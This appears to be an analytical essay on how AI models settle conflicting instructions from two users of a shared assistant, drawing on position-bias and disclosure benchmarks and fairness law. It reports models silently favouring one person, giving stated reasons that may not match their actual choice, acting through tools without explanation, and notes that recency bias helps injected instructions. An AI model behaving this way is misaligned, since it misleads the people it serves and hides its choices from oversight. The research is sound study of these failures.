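The model took one persona's side in 45% of replies, blended the two into a compromise in 30%, answered from each side separately in 23% and refused in 2%. Replies that asked the user to choose a persona counted as refusals, so at most 2% did what Ana would probably want.

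DeepSeek-v3.2, used as a judge, classified 35% of the compromises as leaning towards one persona, and a second judge, GLM-5.2, classified 54% that way. Both judges' results showed the same broad pattern, but the exact share with this hidden lean is uncertain. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of compromises favoured the buyer and 7% the seller.

Lee and colleagues checked two pairs without a judge. For buyer and seller, they compared counter-offers with asking prices, since a lower offer favours the buyer. For the other pair, they counted digits and statistics in replies from a model meant to be both an exacting quantitative analyst and a plain-speaking explainer. Many of these replies contained far fewer than replies from the analyst alone, which supports the finding that the compromises leaned towards plain language.

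The wording of the prompt also affected how the model handled the conflict. Describing each persona under its own name ("As a buyer…", "As a seller…") made separate answers more common, while merging the descriptions without names made one-sided answers more common. On average, about 28% of replies would have had to change category for two of these wordings to produce the same mix of answers, compared with 3% for ordinary paraphrases. The way an application names Ana and Ben in its prompt could therefore partly determine whether Ana sees two itineraries or just Ben's.

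### Why the order of the personas mattered less

Assistants in WhoWins usually followed the first of two instructions in one message, but only 52.5% of the persona replies that leaned either way favoured the persona that came first. Coming first instead of second moved the average reply towards a persona by only 0.1 on the scale from −2 to +2.

That average combines larger effects in opposite directions. In the next table, a positive number means a persona had more influence when it came first, and a negative number means it had more when it came second.

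| Pair of personas | Effect of coming first |
|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | +0.83 |
| Risk-seeking and risk-averse | +0.64 |
| Introvert and extravert | +0.24 |
| Affirming and challenging | +0.06 |
| Quantitative and plain | −0.06 |
| Helpful and cautious | −0.25 |
| Deontologist and utilitarian | −0.30 |
| Conservative and progressive | −0.32 |

The average size of the effect, ignoring direction, is 0.34, about three times the pooled figure. Order mattered in some of these conflicts, but it didn't consistently favour the first or second persona. The effect was 0.30 with the wording "You are both a … and a …" and less than 0.05 with the other two wordings.

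The kind of conflict probably explains much of the difference from WhoWins. The options in WhoWins were meant to be equally reasonable, whereas a model answering a question about betting a day's income has other reasons to prefer caution or risk, and can also blend the two views. Ana and Ben's conflict is more like those in WhoWins, because their trains are equally good and nobody can take both.

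*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put pairs of contradictory requirements into a single instruction, in both orders, and found that models were more likely to follow whichever came later. This is the opposite of the WhoWins result for one message. ConInstruct used different models, and its requirements concerned content, keywords and phrases, so either difference could explain the conflicting results. A developer who combines Ana's and Ben's requests in one message would have to test the particular model to find out whether it favours the first or the second.

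### Detecting a conflict and telling the user

ConInstruct also measures how often models tell the user about a conflict. Its 100 basic instructions cover tasks like writing an email or a plan, with requirements such as length, format and style. The researchers added requirements that contradicted existing ones, such as at least ten sentences in an email that had to have exactly five.

When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "yes" would score about 67%.

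Models were much worse at telling the user about conflicts. Given an instruction with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases, meeting some requirements and dropping others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, mentioning the conflict in 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in the other 9% it resolved the conflict without asking and said so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts in 32% of replies when there were one or two, and in 64% when there were five or six. Ana and Ben have only one conflict, so their assistant may be less likely to mention it than one given many conflicts.

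The kind of conflict matters too. According to Laddha and colleagues, PRIME (Javed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of prompts with incompatible instructions, found that the kind of conflict influenced the behaviour of five open-weight models more than their size did.

Disclosure was even rarer in WhoWins. Between 0.14% and 2.92% of decided replies to conflicts between two sources mentioned the conflict or hedged. OpenAI's gpt-oss models did so most often.

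Laddha and colleagues identified these replies by searching for fixed keyword patterns, which can miss unusual phrasing. A reply such as "I've booked the evening train, as Ben asked" might not match any pattern, though it would tell Ana what she needs to know. The count also leaves out replies that asked a question instead of acting. The count is therefore a good measure of how rarely a model acts and openly mentions a conflict, but not of how often it responds well to one.

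Models that act through tools may write nothing. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* found that in 89% of 1,383 runs, the model did not disclose the conflict between a user's saved memory and a written procedure. When the model acted by calling a tool, it wrote no text with the call in 98.8% of runs. An assistant could still explain after the tool returns a result, but by then it may have bought Ana a non-refundable ticket.

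### Failing to notice

Some conflicts are harder to spot than one between a request for five sentences and a request for ten. Suppose Ana mentions early on that she has to be home by six, and Ben later asks for the evening train. The model has to connect the two messages to detect the conflict.

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) tested 16 models on conflicts like this within one user's conversation. In one example, a user plans a trip for a wife and children, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. On average, models recognised the conflict in only 20% of ordinary replies, and the best model did so in 32%.

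The researchers then asked the models to classify each new message as normal dialogue, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict. The models identified only 25% of the implicit conflicts on average, and often labelled the rest as normal dialogue. They were more likely to label a conflict correctly when their explanation included the actual reason for it. This suggests that in many of the silent replies the model had not noticed the conflict, whereas models could nearly always describe the persona conflicts when asked.

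However, asking a model to identify conflicts isn't a perfect test of whether it notices them. GPT-5.5 recognised 30% of the conflicts in its ordinary replies but only 12% in the classification task. Some models may be too cautious in labelling conflicts that they would have raised in conversation.

A model's reasoning would give better evidence that it noticed a conflict but didn't mention it. The medical model, for example, noted a drug's withdrawal in its reasoning but left it out of its answer. Laddha and colleagues stored their models' reasoning but didn't score it. Where a reply didn't mention the conflict, researchers could check whether the model had discussed it in its reasoning before choosing which instruction to follow. This would still miss anything a model worked out without writing it down.

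### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A model that discloses a conflict may still give the wrong reason for its choice. In one WhoWins trial, Qwen3.5-27B listed five conflicting instructions, said it would follow "the most immediate and explicit instruction given in the current turn", and then followed the user. It clearly disclosed the conflict, but a single reply can't show whether immediacy decided the outcome.

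The model reads the instructions in only one order, so its context doesn't show what it would have done if the order were reversed. If it tells Ana that it chose Ben's evening train because he wrote last, an order-swap test can check that reason. If the assistant usually still books that train when Ben's message comes first, it didn't choose the train because he wrote last. None of these disclosure studies tests models' stated reasons this way.

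The earlier instruction also won more often when the reply mentioned the conflict or hedged. For Qwen 3, in conflicts between two sources, it won 33% of the time with such a mention or hedge, and 13% without. For Qwen 3.5, the figures were 44% and 28%. Noticing a conflict might make a model less likely to follow the latest message automatically, but models might also mention conflicts more often when the earlier instruction is stronger. If the same pattern holds in group chats, Ana's earlier instruction would lose more often when the assistant doesn't tell her about the conflict.

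### Telling a model to report conflicts

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to look for conflicts and ask for clarification if it finds any. To test this, He and colleagues put such a prompt before each instruction, using instructions with one conflict and instructions with none.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without → with the prompt | Asked needlessly with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
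| GPT-4o | 1% → 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% → 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% → 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% → 84% | 22% |

Without the prompt, none of the models asked a needless question. The large improvement shows that much of the silence came from the models' default behavior rather than from limits on what they could detect.

The share of questions that are needless depends on how common conflicts are. If 50 of 1,000 requests contain a conflict, GPT-4o at these rates would ask 48 useful questions and 380 needless ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku would ask 42 and 209. People would soon stop reading the questions. The needless counts are probably too high for ordinary chat, because the conflict-free instructions averaged 139 words and had six kinds of requirements, which gave the models many chances to flag a conflict that wasn't there. All four models also date from 2024.

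A short note would interrupt people less than a question. The assistant could hold the evening seats and write that Ana had asked for the morning, leaving her time to object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved a conflict itself and said so in 11% of replies without the prompt from He and colleagues, and in none with it. A prompt might work better if it asked for a note when the action is reversible and a question when it isn't, but this would need testing.

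Developers could also use a separate model to check for conflicts before the assistant replies. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,487 examples, and it detected conflicts better than the much larger Claude Opus 4.8. But their categories assume a single user. They treat a message that directly replaces an earlier value as an explicit revision, so a checker trained this way would probably label Ben's request for the evening train as a change of mind.

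*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) includes a prompt for a similar check, in which a model looks for conflicts without doing the task. The model should report a conflict only if the latest message would violate an earlier instruction of higher priority, and any warning goes to the assistant, not to the people in the chat. Ana and Ben have the same rank, so the correct output for their disagreement is "no conflict". A checker for shared chats would need to know who wrote each message and have a separate category for disagreements between people of the same rank.

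## Whether this amounts to an undisclosed priority scheme

If Ana finds out that the assistant dropped her request, she might put it down to a mistake. She might also suspect that the assistant ranks her and Ben in a way that nobody has told her about. It would be fair to call such a pattern an undisclosed priority scheme if it passed three tests:

- Prediction: someone who knows the order, layout or number of the requests can guess the winner clearly better than someone who doesn't.
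- Advantage: the pattern favours some people in a way that no stated rule allows.
- Notice: the people it affects don't know about it.

The prediction test needs a baseline. In the earlier example, the assistant books the morning train in 80% of runs when Ana writes first and in 40% when Ben does. Someone who doesn't know the order should always guess "morning", and will be right 60% of the time. Someone who knows it should guess "morning" when Ana is first and "evening" when Ben is, and will be right 70% of the time. The order can therefore matter a lot to Ana, whose chances change by 40 points, even though knowing it improves a guess about any single booking by only 10.

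### Applying the tests

The options in WhoWins are balanced, so a blind guess between two instructions is right half the time. Here, a pattern passes the prediction test if guessing from order alone is right at least two-thirds of the time. That threshold is a judgement, and fewer models would pass a stricter one. The table shows how many of the configurations tested by Laddha and colleagues meet the threshold when only decided replies are counted.

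| Pattern | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two instructions wins, in one message | 10 of 10 | 14 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| Later instruction wins, among user, tool and memory messages | 10 of 10 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 2 |
| Later instruction wins, between separate user and memory messages only | 4 of 10 | 4 of 14 | 0 of 2 |

Primacy within a message is the most plausible candidate for an undisclosed scheme. It passes the prediction test in every configuration, and OpenAI's published rules don't give the first line of a message any priority. Ana and Ben also can't see whether the application has merged their messages. Primacy benefits whoever the application lists first, so if it lists people alphabetically, Ana will always have the advantage.

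This conclusion applies to conflicts like those in WhoWins, where the options are about equally good. A study by He and colleagues found the opposite pattern with other models and other kinds of requirements.

Whether recency across messages amounts to an undisclosed scheme depends on the model. The gpt-oss models fail the prediction test. OpenAI publishes a rule that the later message wins, but these models don't reliably follow it. The Qwen 3 models favour later messages much more, but they come from Alibaba, so OpenAI's rule doesn't describe their behaviour. The pattern could count as an undisclosed scheme in those models if neither Alibaba nor the travel company has told travellers about it. The case is weaker when both messages are in the user role, the closest match to Ana and Ben, because fewer than half of the Qwen 3 configurations reach the threshold there.

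Under OpenAI's rule, Ben gains nothing by repeating himself unless Ana writes in between, but nobody has shown that extra copies would get him the train either. Schuster and colleagues found that a second copy had a large effect, but their finding concerned facts in small open models.

Studies of pressure over several turns differ on when models give way. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* found that most lasting concessions came at the first push. In *FIGS* (2026), another test of sycophancy, 94% of the failures came after the assistant's first reply, and the share rose with each reply up to the fifth, partly because a model can't give way to pressure before the user has applied any. Repetition may even reduce sycophancy in some models. *Talked Out of the Truth* found that two of five models showed less sycophancy in their written reasoning under repeated pressure than in a single turn, with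 a drop of 26 points for Grok-4.2-Reasoning. Persistence therefore hasn't been shown to predict whose instruction an assistant follows when two people conflict.

We can only infer how the notice test applies to the three patterns, because none of these studies asked users what they believed about order. Most people probably don't know about these patterns. Laddha and colleagues point out that companies that host models add system prompts and input handling that users can't see, so even a careful user couldn't work out how the full prompt is laid out.

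### Errors and noise

One objection is that these patterns are too irregular to be a scheme, and that a company has nothing to disclose if nobody can write down the rule. The patterns differ between models, and among the personas that Lee and colleagues tested, the effect of order changed direction depending on the subject. In WhoWins, even the reference forecast was right about the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies. The next version of a model could also reverse the pattern.

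This is right about some conflicts, such as those between personas. But WhoWins forecast conflicts among three or five sources, where a blind guess would be right about 33% or 20% of the time. An accuracy of 44% to 70% leaves many outcomes unpredicted, but still shows a good deal of regularity.

Differences between models also matter less to Ana than to a researcher, because she uses only one assistant at a time. If she always writes first and her assistant follows the later message 75% of the time, about as often as Qwen3-14B did in one WhoWins test, each booking she loses would look like bad luck to her. But over 20 disagreements she would get her way about five times, and if a fair coin decided each one, she would get her way five or fewer times only about 2% of the time.

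### A published and sensible rule

Defenders of recency could say that every tie rule favours someone, and that "the later message wins" is a good one. It is simple, it fits the way people correct themselves in conversation, and it works even if the assistant can't tell who is speaking. OpenAI has published the rule. If Ana hasn't read it, it is no more concealed from her than a railway's refund conditions that she never opened.

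This objection succeeds for an OpenAI model that receives separate messages and follows the rule, because the advantage is disclosed. The rule could still be unfair, because its best justification is that people may withdraw their own requests, and Ben is not withdrawing his own.

Publishing a rule can also create new grounds for complaint. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022), a philosophical study of arbitrary decisions in hiring and lending, considers an employer who announces the qualifications for a job. Applicants who spend time applying on that basis may have a right to expect the employer to use those qualifications. Suppose Ben has read OpenAI's rule and waits to write last, but the travel application merges the messages and the model follows Ana's because it comes first. Ben relied on the published rule, so he has a better complaint than Ana would have had if the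 model had followed his message.

Creel and Hellman doubt that reliance is usually enough to bind an employer. An employer may learn from the interviews that she had misunderstood what the job required, and hire someone with different qualities. The travel company doesn't have that excuse, because it has learned nothing new about who should choose the train. Its result changed because of how the software packed the messages.

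### Outcomes without mechanisms

A third defence is that Ana needs to know only what happened. If the assistant writes "I've booked the evening train, although Ana asked for the morning", she can object without understanding position bias. An explanation of the mechanism might also be wrong, or teach people to exploit it.

For one booking that the travellers can still cancel, this is largely right, and a plain report of the outcome would help Ana more than an explanation of how transformers work. Over a year of bookings, such a report would help her less. Creel and Hellman list several uses for explanations, such as exposing reasons that a decision-maker shouldn't have used, letting people correct false information and showing them what to do differently next time. If Ana learns only that she lost, she may conclude that Ben made a better case. Knowing that the assistant tends to follow the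 last message would let her write again or ask the company to change that behaviour.

Keeping the mechanism undisclosed also gives an advantage to anyone who discovers it. If Ben notices that the last message usually wins, he can use this every week while Ana tries to write more persuasive requests. Telling both of them might lead to a pointless race to write last, but Ana could then compete too. A nontechnical disclosure would be enough, such as "When two people disagree, this assistant often follows the last message."

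### Intention and adoption

"Scheme" can mean a plot or just an arrangement, as in a pension scheme. The looser meaning suits Ana's complaint better, because she misses the same train and would have needed the same warning whether or not anyone planned the pattern. Intention matters more for blame, since a company that deliberately favoured business customers and hid it would deserve a harsher judgement than one whose model picked up the pattern in training.

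A company that finds a pattern and leaves it alone falls between these cases. Suppose the travel company runs an order-swap test in May, finds that whoever it lists first wins 85% of the time, and releases the assistant in June without telling anyone. The company didn't design the pattern, but it knew about it, could have acted and chose not to, so we can reasonably say it adopted the pattern. The company might reply that it couldn't retrain a model it rents from someone else. That could excuse the pattern but not the failure to disclose it, since a warning would take only one line of text.

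Under this standard, measuring a pattern makes a company responsible for it, which gives companies a reason not to measure. One answer is to hold them responsible for what they should have tested, given the stakes and the difficulty of testing. Testing is now easier because Laddha and colleagues have released WhoWins as a software package that anyone can install.

OpenAI has clearly adopted recency between separate messages, because it published the rule. There appears to be no public evidence that a developer has measured primacy between two users in its own products and left it in place, so it remains unproven that any developer has adopted that pattern. Adoption would be more plausible if developers read the research and still left the pattern in place.

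### Whether an arbitrary rule wrongs anyone

A pattern could pass all three tests and still wrong nobody. Creel and Hellman argue that people have no general right to non-arbitrary decisions. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary", including unpredictable and unconstrained by rules, and settle on calling a decision arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A lender who rejects good borrowers because of a poor algorithm loses money, but they argue that it would be odd to say she owes it to the borrowers to pursue her own profit efficiently.

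This argument helps the travel company less than it helps the lender, because the lender acts for herself, while the assistant is supposed to act for Ana and Ben. Creel and Hellman accept that a decision-maker may sometimes have a duty to serve the person affected. In that case, the decision is wrong because it fails that duty, whether or not it is arbitrary. Ana's best complaint is therefore that the assistant was working for her too and set her request aside for a reason unrelated to her interests. Its reliance on the order of two lines of text is only evidence for that complaint.

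They do find a moral problem when the same flawed system decides many cases. If one employer rejects applicants who wear purple shoelaces, those applicants can try elsewhere. If most employers use the same software, the same people may be rejected for nearly every job, even though no single rejection wronged them. A widely used model could apply the same position bias to a family's holidays, a team's meetings and a club's budget. Someone who habitually speaks first, or whose shifts make them reply late, might lose out in all three.

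The comparison has limits. A train time matters much less than a job, and Creel and Hellman say the concern is less grave in less important areas of life. Ana can also change the time she writes more easily than an applicant can change the features that an algorithm penalizes, but only if someone tells her that the timing matters. Disclosure would therefore help her more than it would help many of those applicants.

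### Other rules that depend on order

People accept many rules that turn on order, and for good reasons. Few of those reasons carry over to a shared assistant.

Lawyers have a maxim that a later law prevails over an earlier one of the same rank. It makes sense because a legislature can repeal its own laws and publishes the new ones. This reasoning fits a lone traveller who changes her mind, but Ana and Ben are more like two legislatures of equal standing, neither of which can repeal the other's laws. The maxim also has a limit, since a later general law normally leaves an earlier, more specific one in place. An assistant could apply the same limit. If Ana has specified two tickets on the 8:10 and Ben later writes that he generally prefers evenings, the assistant shouldn't treat his remark as cancelling her instruction.

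Databases are a closer technical match. When a database keeps copies on several machines, two copies may accept different values for the same item. Under a policy called "last writer wins", the system keeps the value with the latest timestamp and silently discards the other. Engineers accept this when the copies have to agree and a lost update does little harm, as with the time a user was last online. When every update matters, they can keep both values and let the application or a person reconcile them. Ana's request matters to her, so an assistant should take the second approach. Last writer wins can also be arbitrary, because when two people write at almost the same moment, a small error in one machine's clock can determine whose value survives.

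Primacy within a message resembles the effect of ballot order. Candidates listed first often gain some votes for that reason alone, especially when voters know little about the choices. A printed ballot has to list someone first, so some US states, including Ohio and California, rotate the names between areas. Each voter may still favour the top name, but the advantage is spread across the candidates. Rotation works because an election has many voters. In a single booking, only the assistant decides, so rotation wouldn't make the outcome fairer. A group that books a trip every week could benefit if the application alternated whose instructions came first.

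"First come, first served" is acceptable in a queue because people can see the queue, know that arriving early counts, and each want something for themselves. If an application merges messages in order of arrival, primacy produces much the same result as a queue. But Ana and Ben didn't know they were queuing, and whoever is first also decides when the other person travels.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* leaves companies largely free to choose how they rank things but requires them to explain their rankings. Under Article 5, online marketplaces must set out the "main parameters determining ranking" in their terms and give the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines must publish a similar description and keep it up to date. A seller can then understand why her goods appear on page four, and perhaps improve their position.

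Several details would suit shared assistants well:

- The main parameters can include presentational features that have little or nothing to do with the product itself, much as the position of a message has little to do with the merits of a request.
- The description should rest on actual data about how much each parameter matters, so a company couldn't just describe what its designers had intended.
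- Companies don't have to disclose their algorithms, or details that would let people manipulate search results in ways that deceive or harm consumers.

However, the regulation wouldn't help Ana, because it protects businesses that sell to consumers through a platform and excludes services that connect only private individuals. Two travellers who disagree would have no claim, though a railway whose trains appear in an assistant's list might have one if the service met the other conditions.

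Even that protection is uncertain. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, explains that the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, arguing that newer laws had made much of it redundant. He also notes that an AI agent can buy something from a shop's website even if its provider has no contract with the shop, so it may fall outside the definition of the services covered. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that the wider package was still heading into negotiations between the EU institutions in October 2026. The comparison is useful for the kind of duty the regulation creates, which another law or a company's own policy could extend to people who share an assistant.

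### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with order, repetition and silence at once, and each gives someone a new way to gain an advantage.

| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost | Who gains | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated tie rule | People know in advance who wins | Someone has to justify the rule, and the model has to follow it | Whoever the rule favours | Whoever can arrange to meet its condition |
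| Asking both people | The assistant no longer chooses for them | Delay and extra messages | Neither, unless delay favours one of them | Whoever would lose less if they booked nothing |
| Reporting the conflict | The loser finds out | Some unnecessary notes | Ana, who can object, though Ben keeps the booking until she does | Ben, if he asks when Ana is asleep |
| Random choice | Order and repetition stop mattering | It ignores how much each person needs the result | Ana and Ben equally | Anyone who can force another draw |
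| Order-swap audits | The company learns what its assistant does | Repeated testing of every version | Future users, if the company acts | Readers of the results, if the bias remains |

Who can gain from a tie rule, and how, depends on the rule. If the account holder decides, Ben can gain by opening the account himself. If the first request stands, Ana can send a hasty request just to reserve her place. If the latest request counts, Ben can wait until just before the booking to send his. A rule or habit that favours the latest text can also help outsiders. Laddha and colleagues warn that recency favours instructions injected by attackers, and a web page that the assistant reads after both travellers have written is more recent than either traveller's message.

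Stating a rule doesn't guarantee that the model applies it, as the tests of numbered priorities showed. For a rule as simple as "the account holder decides", an ordinary program could look up the account holder and pass only that person's choice of train to the model.

Asking both travellers is the most respectful option when they have equal standing, but it isn't neutral. If the morning train is nearly full and the evening one is empty, delay helps Ben. If he would be almost as happy to stay at home, he can refuse to agree until Ana gives in. A deadline limits this, but the company then needs a rule for what happens if they still haven't agreed when it passes.

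A report leaves the bias in place and requires the loser to act. Ana has to read the message, decide it is worth arguing and reply before the tickets become non-refundable. Some people will do this much more readily than others, so a report alone may shift the advantage from the last writer to the most assertive person.

Creel and Hellman recommend random choice for a related problem. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified, and two equally accurate algorithms that each miss one qualified person. One algorithm rejects Juan and the other rejects Alice. If every employer uses the same algorithm, the same person loses every time. Picking an algorithm at random for each decision gives both of them a chance, with little or no loss to the employers. Creel and Hellman argue that the wish to be fair can be a reason for holding a lottery, which answers the possible objection that a lottery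 rejects people for no reason.

A random draw would suit Ana and Ben because their trains are equally good, but it would be a bad method if Ana had to reach a hospital by noon. An ordinary program should make the draw, since a model asked to pick at random could carry its position bias into the choice. The program should draw only once, because if Ben could ask for another draw whenever he lost, he would have an 88% chance of getting the evening train within three draws. A draw also rewards insincere objections, since someone who barely cares about the time can get an even chance just by disagreeing.

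Shuffling the messages is a weaker kind of randomisation that works like ballot rotation. In the example with rates of 80% and 40%, a random order would give Ana the morning train 60% of the time, whoever wrote first. That removes the advantage from order, but not the assistant's existing bias towards mornings or Ana. Shuffling can also make a conversation unintelligible if one message answers another.

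A company can use an order-swap audit to find out whether it has a problem and whether a remedy has worked, but the audit changes nothing by itself. It should also cover merged messages and repeated requests, and the company would have to rerun it whenever the model or the layout changed. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help an attacker place an instruction where a model is most likely to follow it. The same knowledge would help Ben, so a company that publishes an audit should also fix the problems it finds or warn everyone in the chat.

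The company could also run a small version of the test before each booking. The assistant would consider the requests in both orders, with its tools disconnected, and book only if the two answers matched. At the same 80% and 40% rates, and assuming the two runs are independent, both answers would be the morning train 32% of the time and the evening train 12% of the time. In the other 56% of cases, the assistant would ask Ana and Ben to decide. This roughly doubles the computation. It also removes the advantage from order but strengthens any other bias in the model, so 73% of the bookings that go ahead would be for the morning train, compared with 60% under a random order.

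If anyone can cancel a booking, reporting the conflict may be enough. For non-refundable train tickets, the assistant could ask Ana and Ben to agree by a set time and tell them at the start that a single draw will decide if they don't. Ben could still refuse to compromise and take his even chance, but writing last or writing three times would no longer improve his odds.
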